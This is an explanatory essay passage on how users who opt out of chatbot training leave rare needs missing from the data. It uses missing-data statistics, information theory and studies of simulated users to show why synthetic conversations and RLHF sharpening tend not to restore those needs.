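# How synthetic conversations lose the rare needs of users missing from training data

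## Who is missing from chatbot data and what is generated in their place

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot is a language model that a company has trained to give useful replies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) outlines the two stages of this training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, the company teaches it to reply well, for instance by showing it queries with ideal answers or by rewarding replies that a second model grades highly. Conversations with real users are useful in post-training because they record what people want from an assistant and how they ask for it.

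The *consent gap* is the difference between all the conversations users have with an assistant and those the developer may use for training. *Absent users* are the people whose conversations the developer may not use, because they refused, a rule excluded them, or nobody asked them. A *consenting user* is anyone whose conversations the developer may use, whether they considered the choice and agreed or never opened the settings menu.

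The gap matters most in the *tail* of the distribution, which holds the rare needs, preferences and ways of talking to an assistant. If a million people ask for ordinary dinner recipes and a tenth of them withhold their data, the developer still has 900,000 examples and will hardly notice. But if only twelve people need recipes that suit both kidney failure and a religious fast, whether the developer learns anything about that need depends on whether two or ten of them withhold their data.

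A developer can make up the lost volume with *synthetic conversations*, in which a model called the *generator* writes the user's turns and usually the assistant's as well. The generator can produce as many conversations as the developer wants, but whether they restore the missing variety depends on the information available to it.

### From a seed to a training example

Pipelines for generating synthetic conversations differ between developers, but typical ones share the same few steps. The developer starts with seeds, which are either a list of topics or a sample of real conversations from consenting users. In an invented example, the seed is the topic "planning meals with a health condition".

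The next step is to create a *persona*, a written description of a person for a model to play, such as a 68-year-old retired bus driver who has diabetes and cooks for himself. The developer also has to decide how often each kind of person should appear. *Density matching* means generating each kind of user as often as it occurs in the population, so that a need found in one person in 100,000 appears in about one conversation in 100,000. *Support coverage* means generating every kind of user at least sometimes, however rare. Density matching requires knowing how common each need is, while support coverage requires only a list of the needs that exist. However, a developer who has never seen a need may not think to list it.

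The generator then writes the bus driver's messages. If it writes them one at a time, reacting to each reply, it is called a *user simulator*. Generators tend to produce common outputs more often, and rare ones less often, than these appear in their source data. This is called *mode narrowing*, and it can happen in a single round. A real bus driver might ask how to keep his daughter from finding out that he has been skipping his insulin to save money, but the simulated one is therefore likely to ask, in tidy sentences, for a low-sugar dinner.

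A model, often the same one, writes the assistant's replies. A filter then discards conversations that look poor, unsafe, repetitive or implausible. Many filters compare the conversations with *reference data*, the real data a developer uses to score, filter or validate generated examples. The developer uses the remaining conversations for post-training. If the newly trained model later generates data for its successor, the process repeats with the first round's output as part of its material. *Model collapse* is the degradation, including the loss of tails, that can occur when models train over several rounds on the outputs of earlier ones.

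Real users can thus influence a synthetic conversation through the seeds, the estimate of how common each need is, and the reference data. Only consenting users have this influence. Absent users can be represented only to the extent that the generator has learned about such people from other text, which has its own limits.

It is unclear how often companies use this pipeline to fill the consent gap in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic do not state on their settings pages whether generated conversations replace those that users refused to share for training, though they do explain in some detail whose conversations they do not use.

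### Who the settings leave out

As of autumn 2026, companies usually train on consumer conversations until the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and users can turn it off with a switch labeled "Improve the model for everyone". People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also turn it off, but only for the browser they are using. Microsoft trains on Copilot conversations unless the user opts out or belongs to a group the company excludes.

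Gemini users can stop Google from using their future chats to improve its models by turning off a setting called Keep activity and not sending feedback, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). In an earlier version of the notice (Google, 2025), the activity setting was on by default for users aged 18 or over.

In its privacy policy changes of September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it may use consumer chats and coding sessions "if you choose to allow us to". BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reported that new users see the setting when they sign up. This means people who would never have looked for the setting see it, although people also click through sign-up choices quickly.

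Opting out does not keep all of a user's chats out of training. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic promises to stop using stored chats in future training runs too, but the chats stay in runs that have already started and in finished models. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, and Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats along with any feedback. Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers for safety research and for its internal trust and safety models.

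Developers therefore do receive a small number of conversations from absent users. These conversations over-represent people who felt strongly enough about a reply to rate it and people whose messages set off a safety filter, so they are not a representative sample of what absent users want.

Other people are absent without having chosen to be. Microsoft does not train on conversations from signed-in users under 18, anyone who is not signed in, or users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. OpenAI's settings pages list no such blanket age rule, but a parent or guardian may control the setting on a linked teenager's account. In Google's 2025 notice, users under 18 had to turn the activity setting on themselves.

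Business contracts also keep some users out of the training data. By default, OpenAI does not train on its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its API. Microsoft excludes organisational accounts and anyone who uses Copilot in Word, Excel or other Microsoft 365 apps on a personal or family subscription. Google warns that work and school accounts may have different terms.

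These rules protect people, and the law in many places requires something like them, but they exclude some needs more than others. A nurse who asks an assistant in her hospital's workspace about a dosage is missing from the data, and so is a student who struggles with an essay on a university account. Microsoft tells users that more diverse conversations will help its models better "understand and serve important regional languages, geographies, cultural references". If that is right, Copilot serves its users in Nigeria and Vietnam less well than it could.

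A much larger group falls outside the consent gap because they don't use chatbots and so have no conversations to withhold. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 51% of US adults said they never use a chatbot, as did 77% of those aged 65 and over. Of the non-users, 54%, or a little over a quarter of all US adults, gave concern about how companies would use their personal information as a major reason. This is their main worry, and it is close to the one that leads users to opt out. A model that learns only from current users will not learn what these non-users would have asked.

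### The published picture of usage

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, studied what people use ChatGPT for by sampling one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards. Automated classifiers sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so that no member of the team read them. The researchers excluded users who had opted out of training, said they were under 18, or were not logged in, as well as deleted conversations and banned or inactive accounts. The study did not cover business or education plans. A second set of samples, from roughly 130,000 users, also excludes those who opted out of training.

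The exclusions affect the published breakdown of messages by use, but not the total. OpenAI counted about 2.6 billion messages a day across all consumer plans in June 2025. The breakdown, including the finding that 73% of messages were unrelated to work, comes from the restricted sample. In effect, the researchers count messages from people who opted out but assume those people have the same habits as people who did not. This probably does little harm for common uses, but it is more worrying for a sensitive topic such as "Relationships and Personal Reflection", which made up 1.9% of messages. If people who talk about their marriages opt out of training more readily than people who want help with a spreadsheet, the true share is higher, and nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

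OpenAI now also publishes running figures in *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026 from individual accounts only. OpenAI warns there that the data probably under-represent business and technical uses. The main Signals page does not mention training opt-outs.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured the same problem among websites. It looked for opt-outs, which are instructions on a website that tell AI companies not to train on its content. It drew mainly on lists of sites under the national domains of five European countries. The lists came from Common Crawl, an organisation whose crawler collects much of the web text in AI training sets, and they omit sites that block the crawler. A comparison with a random sample from the full Slovak domain registry showed that the lists miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs. That fraction does not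 apply to chatbot users, but the error arises in the same way, because people who refuse to share their data are missing from the data that would show what they are like.

### Three ways to be missing

The damage done by missing data depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians have a standard classification of these reasons, which goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. In the notation used here, *N* is whether a user has a particular need, *X* is the traits the developer has on file, such as age band, country and subscription, and *R* = 1 if the developer may use that person's conversations.

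Absence may have nothing to do with need or with anything else about the person:

P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *N*) = P(*R* = 1)

If a software fault switches training off for a random tenth of accounts, a need that 1% of all users have will still show up, on average, in 1% of the remaining users. Statisticians call the lost data "missing completely at random". Even in this mild case, the rarest needs can disappear by chance. If only three users have a need and each instead has a 30% chance of being absent, the probability that all three are absent is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If only one user has it, the probability is 30%.

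Absence may also follow from traits on file, and from nothing further once those traits are known:

P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *N*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*)

Suppose half of users over 65 opt out and hardly any younger users do, but among the over-65s, those who ask about hearing aids are no more likely to opt out than those who ask about gardening. The data will then contain too few questions about hearing aids, but a developer who knows users' ages can correct for this by counting each remaining older user twice. This case is usually called "missing at random", a misleading name because the absence is not random. The correction works only if some users from the group remain. Copilot's rule on under-18s fits the definition because it depends only on recorded age, but it leaves no usable conversations from that age group to weight.

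In the remaining case, called "missing not at random", absence depends on the need itself, even among people whose recorded traits are identical. A man who has just received an HIV diagnosis turns training off before he asks how to tell his partner. Another man of the same age, in the same city and on the same plan, asks about football and leaves the setting alone. Suppose 10,000 of a million users have a stigmatised illness. If 90% of the healthy users allow training but only 40% of the ill ones do, the developer has data from 891,000 healthy users and 4,000 ill ones. The illness now appears in 0.45% of consenting users instead of 1%. The developer could not tell from those conversations alone whether ill users opted out more often, or whether only 0.45% of all users have the illness and everyone opts out at the same rate.

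Losing 6,000 of the 10,000 users shrinks the data and may also skew it. The 4,000 who stay are the ones who did not mind, and they may well ask different things from those who left.

The design of the assistants makes this third pattern easy to fall into. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer temporary chats, which their companies do not use for training. A person can therefore leave training on all year and open a temporary chat for the one conversation about a miscarriage or a debt. A count of accounts would still include that person as a consenting user. Microsoft tells people not to give Copilot confidential or sensitive data that they would not want the company to use, and its examples include health status and sexual orientation. Users who follow this advice will avoid such conversations or keep them so vague that they are of little use for training.

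### Whether absent users differ

So far this is reasoning about what could happen, because there is little direct evidence on chatbot users. The best substitute comes from medicine, where researchers have long had to ask patients for permission to reuse their records. Some hospitals and pharmacies hold basic facts about everyone they ask, so researchers can sometimes compare the people who agreed with those who did not.

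*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review by de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), covers fifteen studies of this kind. Thirteen used an opt-in procedure, in which silence counts as a no, and 84% of the 72,418 people in them agreed. One used an opt-out procedure, in which silence counts as a yes, and its consent rate was 96.8%. The 84% is a rough figure because rates in the individual opt-in studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%, and three large studies supplied more than four fifths of the people. Where researchers asked by post, 56.5% agreed.

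The fifteenth study compared both procedures and shows how much the procedure itself affects the consent rate. Australian researchers randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive one of two letters about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. With the opt-in letter, 21% consented; with the opt-out letter, 95.6% did. Most mothers in both groups never answered. In the first group 120 wrote back to agree, and in the second 25 wrote back to refuse. Silence counted as refusal in the first group and as consent in the second. Lawenda found the same inertia among websites. Opt-outs reach 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when the platform sets them by default, but at most 2.1% when owners have to switch them on.

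ChatGPT and Copilot resemble the opt-out letter because they train on users' conversations by default. This default probably excludes few people through refusal and treats many who never stated a choice as consenting.

The people who consented in the opt-in studies were unrepresentative. Where de Man and colleagues found differences, consenters were more often male, had more education and higher incomes, and were in better health. In the Australian trial, mothers with a university education were over three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. In a British study of patients with anaemia, people from deprived areas had 1.6 times the odds of not consenting. However, three of the four studies that compared the sexes found no difference, and consenters were older in some studies and younger in others.

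In two of the opt-in studies, the patients who did not consent tended to have greater medical needs. Among Dutch patients with a prescription for the epilepsy drug lamotrigine, those who also took antidepressants were about twice as likely not to consent. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, 13% of the patients without consent had cancer that had spread, against 3% of those who consented. Neither study can show that sicker people guard their privacy more closely. In the Dutch study, 567 of the 668 people who did not consent had never replied, perhaps because they were unwell. The New Zealand registry did not separate patients who declined from those who were never offered the form. Under an opt-out rule, most of these people would have stayed in the data. The British study found no link between consent and having colorectal cancer.

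The two studies with an opt-out procedure are closer to the way most assistants work, and their results are more reassuring. One, with 79 refusals, found that refusers were older but found no difference in health status. The other, with 25 refusals, found a small difference between the sexes and none in education or income. With so few refusals, either study could have missed even a strong link between refusing and having an uncommon condition, which would leave people with such conditions underrepresented in the data.

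One small deployment did record how many chatbot users refused to share their data. In *Towards Designing for Resilience*, Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026) describe BizChat, a business-planning assistant they built on OpenAI's models and offered to small business owners through workshops at a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh. A notice asked each user to opt in or out of sharing data with the researchers. The tool worked fully either way, and 18 of the 48 users opted out.

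Of the 48 BizChat users, 18 (37.5%) opted out. That is far above the refusal rates in the two opt-out health studies, and one likely reason is that the notice presented both answers instead of setting a default. The figure is still a weak guide to ChatGPT or Gemini, because these users were refusing a university research project, not model training. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of some larger group, the margin of error would run from about 25% to 52%. Romero Lauro and colleagues collected no detailed demographics, to protect people in a small community, and they excluded the opt-outs from their analysis of usage. The study therefore can't compare the needs of the 18 who opted out with those of the other 30.

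Surveys suggest that many people are reluctant to let companies train AI on their conversations, but some of the most quotable surveys come from companies with a product to sell. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, 58% of 1,944 US adults were uncomfortable with this use of their conversations, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots allow it by default. DuckDuckGo sells privacy and ends its report by recommending its own AI chat service. It reports the answers unweighted, and it presents the discomfort as what people feel once they learn about the practice, so the survey itself may have produced some of that discomfort. People who are uncomfortable also do not necessarily opt out. The finding on awareness is more useful because it fits the evidence on defaults. Many of the users whom developers count as consenting may not know there is a setting.

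Opt-out rates broken down by need would settle most of the question of who is missing from chatbot data. We could then compare the share of people asking about depression, debt or asylum who have training switched off with the share among those asking about recipes. No developer appears to have published these rates. OpenAI and Anthropic explain on their help pages how to turn training off, but they don't give even the overall number of people who have done so. Technology is not the main obstacle, because companies still store conversations excluded from training for a time to run the service, and OpenAI already has classifiers that sort messages by topic without a human reader. It could run them on the accounts that have opted out and release only totals. That would mean analysing the conversations of people who have already refused one use of them, and some of those people would object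 to this use too.

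## When generated data can and cannot restore missing needs

The simplest case is a generator that has learned only from consenting users' conversations, and some arithmetic shows what it can restore.

Let *P* be the distribution of needs among all users, meaning the share of users who have each need. *P_C* is the same distribution among consenting users, *P_A* is the distribution among absent users, and *m* is the share of users who are absent. The full population is a mixture of the two groups:

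*P* = (1 − *m*) *P_C* + *m* *P_A*

The developer can count *m* and measure *P_C*, but it has no usable conversations from which to measure *P_A*. If it fits a generator to the consenting users' conversations and fills the gap with the output, it puts *P_C* where *P_A* belongs:

(1 − *m*) *P_C* + *m* *P_C* = *P_C*

The filled dataset is as large as the full one would have been, but it still has the consenting users' mix of needs.

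### An invented example

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users, and 2,000 of them want help with gambling debts they are hiding from their families. Overall, 20% of users opt out of training, but 60% of those 2,000 do. The developer then builds a generator that copies the remaining data perfectly, with no mode narrowing, and uses it to create 20,000 replacement users.

| Group | Users | Users with the need | Share |
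|---|---|---|---|
| All real users | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Consenting users | 80,000 | 800 | 1% |
| Absent users | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |
| Generated replacements | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| Filled dataset | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

The need is still half as common in the filled dataset as among real users. To match the real rate, the generator would have had to give the need to 6% of its simulated users, which is six times the rate in its source data and could not be inferred from those data.

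A need's shortfall is *m*(*p_A* − *p_C*), where *m* is the share of users who are absent, and *p_A* and *p_C* are the shares of absent and consenting users who have the need. If a fifth of users are absent, and 6% of them have the need compared with 1% of consenting users, the shortfall is 0.2 × (6% − 1%), or one percentage point. If absence is unrelated to the need, the two shares are equal, and copying the consenting users' data preserves the need's overall share. The real opt-out rate is probably well below a fifth, which makes the shortfall smaller for common needs, but the rarest needs can still disappear from the data.

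The 200 generated gamblers are also only variations on the 800 who stayed. If 300 of the absent gamblers wanted to know how to tell a spouse that the house is at risk, and none of the 800 asked about it, perfect copies of the 800's conversations would not include that question, however many the developer generated.

The developer could instead work out what its own data imply about the whole population without guessing about absent users. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains a way to do this that goes back to the economist Charles Manski. Since the developer has no data on absent users, anywhere from 0% to 100% of them could have the need. The share in the full population must then lie between (1 − *m*)*p_C* and (1 − *m*)*p_C* + *m*. For the gamblers, that is between 0.8% and 20.8%. The range is always as wide as the share of users who are absent,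 and generating more conversations does not narrow it. If one in 10,000 consenting users has a need, the range runs from almost 0% to just over 20%, which is too wide to be of use in planning a dataset.

To narrow the range, the developer has to assume or learn something about absent users. *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022) shows how to make such an assumption openly in statistical estimation when some facts about people are missing. The analyst assumes a distribution for the missing part of the mixture, and the estimate is only as good as that assumption. A developer who fills the gap with copies of consenting users also assumes something, namely that absent users have the same needs. This assumption is easier to overlook because it is embedded in 20,000 realistic conversations.

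### More data without more information

*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves a general version of this point using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of users with a need. When a generator learns only from a sample, adding its output to that sample contributes no Fisher information. Given the sample, the output depends only on chance, so the generated records are equally likely whatever the true share is and add no evidence about it.

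The bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new datasets by resampling an existing one, has the same limit. Resampling a million times does not make the original survey any larger. A developer who forgot this could become more confident in a wrong estimate. From 80,000 consenting users, the developer would estimate that 1% have a hidden gambling debt, which is half the true figure, with a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points. If the developer generated copies until there were 8 million users and treated them all as real, the margin would shrink to about 0.007 points, but the estimate would still be 1%.

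Generated data can help an analyst who knows how the original data went missing. Dale and colleagues give the example of a series of coin flips with every second head dropped. An analyst who knows the rule can add heads back. Similarly, a developer that knew 60% of the gamblers had opted out could work out that its 800 cases stood for 2,000. But it would have to learn that figure from somewhere other than the consented conversations.

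A similar result holds for language models that train on generated text, according to Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. Adapting their notation, let *T* be the truth about what users need, *D* the data and *Z* the trained model. If the pipeline is "information-closed", so that *Z* depends only on *D* and chance, a standard theorem gives

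I(*T*; *Z*) ≤ I(*T*; *D*)

where I is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, the model cannot know more about users than the data do. If an outside signal *S* also shapes which outputs the pipeline keeps or rewards, the limit rises to I(*T*; *D*) + I(*T*; *S* | *D*). The second term is whatever *S* reveals about users that the data do not.

This helps explain why generated data have worked so well in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can supply *S*. No comparable program can check whether real users missing from the training data would ask a simulated gambler's question.

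These theorems limit the information in a dataset, but a dataset can become more useful for training without becoming more informative. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained four kinds of generator only on a classifier's own training images, then added the generated images to the training set. Across six datasets, accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others. Ordinary augmentation, which adds flipped, cropped, or otherwise altered copies of real images, matched most of the largest gains. Generating from existing data can therefore help a model make better use of that data.

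Generated data helps much less when the original data contains very few examples of a need. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) warns that when a group has very few real examples, generating more from those few may not make up for the shortage. Neither work is about chatbots, but a generator trained on only three conversations about an illness has much the same problem.

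### Outside sources and the missing test

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in a way that fits the consent gap well, although its cases come mainly from medicine and image generation. A developer has a base dataset and wants a model that works for a target population. The developer generates extra data from an augmentation source, which may be the base dataset itself. Augmentation succeeds if a model trained on the combined data makes fewer errors on the target population than one trained on the base dataset alone. In the consent gap, the base dataset holds the consenting users' conversations and the target population is everyone who uses the assistant.

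Whether generated data can restore missing needs depends first on what the augmentation source contains. If the source is the base dataset itself, which Kulynych and colleagues call bootstrapped augmentation, the generator reproduces the existing imbalance and may make it worse. They accept that this can have modest benefits, much as Kua and Song found, but argue that it can't systematically correct for people the base dataset fails to cover. An external source, such as another institution's dataset, expert knowledge or a pretrained model, can do so if it holds information about the target population that the base dataset lacks. In one medical case they discuss, generated images made diagnostic models more consistent across demographic groups. The generator had learned from outside image collections, including unlabelled images from the setting where the diagnostic model would be used.

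External sources bring in assumptions as well as information. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) considers a hypothetical in which Amazon generates résumés to better represent women in the data behind a biased hiring algorithm. It argues that simulations meant to fill a known gap like this one rely even more on assumptions about the real world than augmentation that starts from collected data. Someone has to decide what a typical missing résumé looks like, just as someone generating conversations for absent users has to decide what, for example, a person with a secret debt would ask.

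The developer also needs to check whether the generated data helped, which Kulynych and colleagues describe as a circular problem. Measuring errors on the target population requires test data from that population, and developers often generate data because they lack it. In their example, a hospital adds synthetic patients to its training data and gets better results in its own tests. If another hospital with different patients then uses the model, it may perform no better than before, or worse, and the first hospital had no way of knowing. By contrast, developers of image generators can check whether synthetic captions make their models follow detailed prompts more closely, because public benchmarks contain such prompts.

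With the consent gap, testing on the available data can mislead the developer. Suppose the developer somehow generates the right 20,000 replacements, including 1,200 gamblers, so that the filled dataset has the need at its true rate of 2%. Compared with a held-out sample of consenting users, where the rate is 1%, the dataset will seem to have twice as many gamblers as it should. The faulty dataset from the table would match that sample's rate exactly.

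Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a developer with a few hundred real examples from the target population may be able to check its synthetic data, even if it could not train on so few, because testing a model takes far less data than training one. This could help with moderately uncommon needs. However, a random sample of 300 users would contain about six of the gamblers, and most likely nobody with a need that ten people in 100,000 have. To test for the rarest needs, the developer would have to look specifically for people who have them, and some of those people have already refused to share their conversations.

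### What a pretrained generator already knows

So far the generator has been trained only on what consenting users said to the assistant. Real generators are language models already trained on a large part of the public web, including forums for gamblers and their families, patients' memoirs, advice columns and leaflets from debt charities. Some of the people who withhold their chats have written such text, and people like them have written much more. A developer can therefore ask the model for a conversation with an indebted gambler even if the developer's own data contains none.

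This is the best argument for filling the consent gap with generated conversations. The simplest version of the arithmetic above fails here because the generator has its own estimate of *P_A* and is no longer limited to *P_C*. *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT-as-scientist* (2023) states more generally that one model's output can usefully train another as long as the two hold different information.

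That condition may fail when the generator and the model in training are the same or closely related, since both were then trained on the same forums. The generated conversations may still train the new model to use that forum text when it acts as an assistant, but they will add little information about gamblers. A developer that has the right to use posts from a debt forum may also do better to work from the posts directly than to generate conversations with a model trained on them. Kua and Song point to earlier image studies in which real pictures, retrieved from the generator's own pretraining data, matched or beat the generated ones.

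There is good evidence that pretraining gives language models knowledge about groups of people. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked people and language models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with direct ratings by at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

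One person's opinion is a noisy guide to the average of a large group. A model's estimate of that average is more accurate on average than one person's opinion whenever the model's squared bias plus its variance is smaller than the variance of opinion within the group. A developer that could reach only three members of a group might well learn more about its average view from a model than from those three people.

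But the advantage shrinks for rarer groups. In a second dataset, of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, Amin and colleagues found that one model's error rose steadily as groups became more specific, for example when they combined race, sex and education. The error was also generally larger for less common racial groups. Human estimators were better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's ratings of particular comments would differ. The study also concerns group averages, and a model can predict a group's average very well yet miss a rare need that a few people in that group have.

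Models similarly know less about rare conditions. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the clinical findings from 2,000 real patient records and asked for a diagnosis. Eight small open-weight models ranked the right disease first in roughly 40% of cases when it affected at least one person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, none of them did so in more than 4.6% of cases. Much larger DeepSeek models narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it, ranking the right disease first in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases involving the rarer diseases.

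Jiang and colleagues could not confirm that a shortage of text about rare diseases explains the gap. The gap persisted among diseases that appear in text equally often, but they had too few matched pairs to settle the question.

Writing about a named disease is easier than diagnosing one from symptoms, so a generator told to play someone with a particular ultra-rare disease could probably produce the right vocabulary, the usual treatments and some of the common worries. The developer can take the names from a medical catalogue. Public text is therefore a reasonable source of topics, terms and known conditions, if someone has written about them where a model could read it. Conversations in private support groups never reach the public web, and forum owners can opt their sites out of AI training, as some of the website owners Lawenda counted have done.

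### Phrasing, preferences and frequency

Text can describe a group of people without showing how they use an assistant. Someone who posts on a gambling forum is writing for strangers who share the problem, and may tell the whole story. The same person might type "can they take my house" to an assistant and leave out the gambling. A generator that has learned about gamblers from the forum will probably put the whole story in the user's first message.

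Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, usually about 40 per group, to complete shopping tasks with a customer service agent that ran on GPT-4o. They compared how often the agent succeeded with these people and with simulated users on the same tasks. The average gap between the two success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers and 18.9 points for both African American Vernacular English speakers and Indian participants. Simulated users were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

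Everyone in the study had the same shopping tasks, so the differences came from how people pursued a request rather than what they needed. Seshadri and colleagues removed identity cues from the instructions, so they compared every group with the same generic simulated user. They found that this user resembled some people more than others. The study did not test a persona that specified a dialect, which might have done better or might have produced a caricature.

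Public text may be an even weaker guide to which answers absent users would prefer. The closest evidence comes from surveys of attitudes. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) had models answer questions on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust as members of more than 600 demographic groups, then compared the answers with the World Values Survey. Accuracy measured how close the model came to each group's real answers, and structure measured whether groups that differ in reality also differ in the simulation. A perfect score on either measure is 1. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median score was about 0.83 for accuracy and 0.06 for structure.

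These models gave roughly plausible answers for most groups, but the answers reflected almost nothing about which groups differ from which. Some models produced at least as much variation between groups as the survey found, but assigned it to the wrong groups. If the same is true of preferences about replies, a generator might give the gamblers a preference for blunt advice that other people actually hold. Extending the survey result to chatbot preferences is a guess, and nobody appears to have tested it on people who opted out.

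The generator also has to reflect how common a need is, and public text is a poor guide because people write about some problems far more than others. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in a depression questionnaire as people of various races, gender identities, incomes and relationship statuses. Keough told them to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group. The answers looked right in individual cases, and 97.3% of the simulated people with elevated scores met a basic diagnostic rule for depression. But 18.2% of all simulated people reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of US adults.

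Keough's simulated people were spread evenly across demographic combinations, unlike real adults, so it is fairer to compare matched groups. Every simulated group he could check scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale. The gaps shrank when he used more recent survey data, but none closed.

These models produced a need too often, while the copying generator in the invented example produced one too rarely. A developer who read the simulated cases one at a time would have noticed neither error. Keough could detect the models' error only because a national health survey had measured depression in the real population. He found no usable benchmark for transgender women or transgender men, so he could not say how far off the models were for them.

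A developer with good statistics can use them to correct the frequency of a need. If it knew from a survey that 2% of its users had a hidden gambling debt, it could solve the mixture formula for the rate among absent users and get 6%. But surveys usually count everyone in a country, including people who never use a chatbot and many who have a problem but would never raise it with an assistant. Density matching is therefore still hard, because pretraining does not reliably supply the frequency and public statistics supply it only in part. Support coverage is easier, since a generator trained on the debt forums has a fair chance of producing such people and roughly what they might ask.

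## How simulated users move towards a typical user

A generator trained on debt forums can write a gambler's conversation, but it may do so less often than gamblers appear in those forums. Its sampling settings favour likely words, its post-training rewarded familiar text, and its developer trained it to be an assistant rather than a user. Each of these can cause mode narrowing in a single round of generation, before any model trains on another model's output.

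### Sampling the likelier words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favours tokens that were already likely.

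Suppose a simulated user's message begins "I need help with my", and the model gives "taxes" a probability of 60%, "marriage" 30% and "gambling" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. A rule that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% would keep "taxes" and "marriage", and "gambling" could never come next, however many conversations the developer generated. Low temperature makes density matching harder, and such a cut-off can also prevent support coverage.

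Developers use these settings because many unlikely tokens are nonsense, though a few lead to a rare need. They can switch the settings off, so this is the easiest cause of narrowing to remove. Post-training changes the model's probabilities, so its effect remains at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature only roughly counteracts that effect and introduces more errors.

### A reward for familiar text

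In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data used in this kind of training, reports that the training often concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses.

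One explanation is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text to novel text. Drawing on Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) states that raters tend to favour responses that were already more probable under the model before it was trained on human ratings, even among equally correct responses. Collecting more ratings does not help, because a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly also reproduces their bias.

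A short derivation shows what this does to rare text. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* before this stage of training, *q*(*x*) its probability afterwards, and *r*(*x*) its reward. The usual method looks for the *q* that maximises

E_q[*r*(*x*)] − *β* KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The first term is the average reward of the texts the new model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and *β* sets its strength. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

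KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

Setting the derivative for each *q*(*x*) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives the best possible *q*:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now suppose the reward has two parts, the text's real quality *u*(*x*) and a bonus for familiarity:

*r*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + *α* log *p*(*x*)

Here *α* is the strength of the raters' typicality bias. Putting this reward into the solution turns the bonus into an extra power of *p*:

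*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) exp(*u*(*x*)/*β*)

Among texts of equal quality, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, which leaves

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)^*γ*, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Any typicality bias makes *γ* greater than 1, which makes likely texts likelier and unlikely ones rarer, an effect called sharpening. If *α* equals *β*, *γ* is 2. A weaker penalty lowers *β* and increases the sharpening. Temperature has the same form, with 1/*T* in place of *γ*, but acts on single tokens instead of whole texts.

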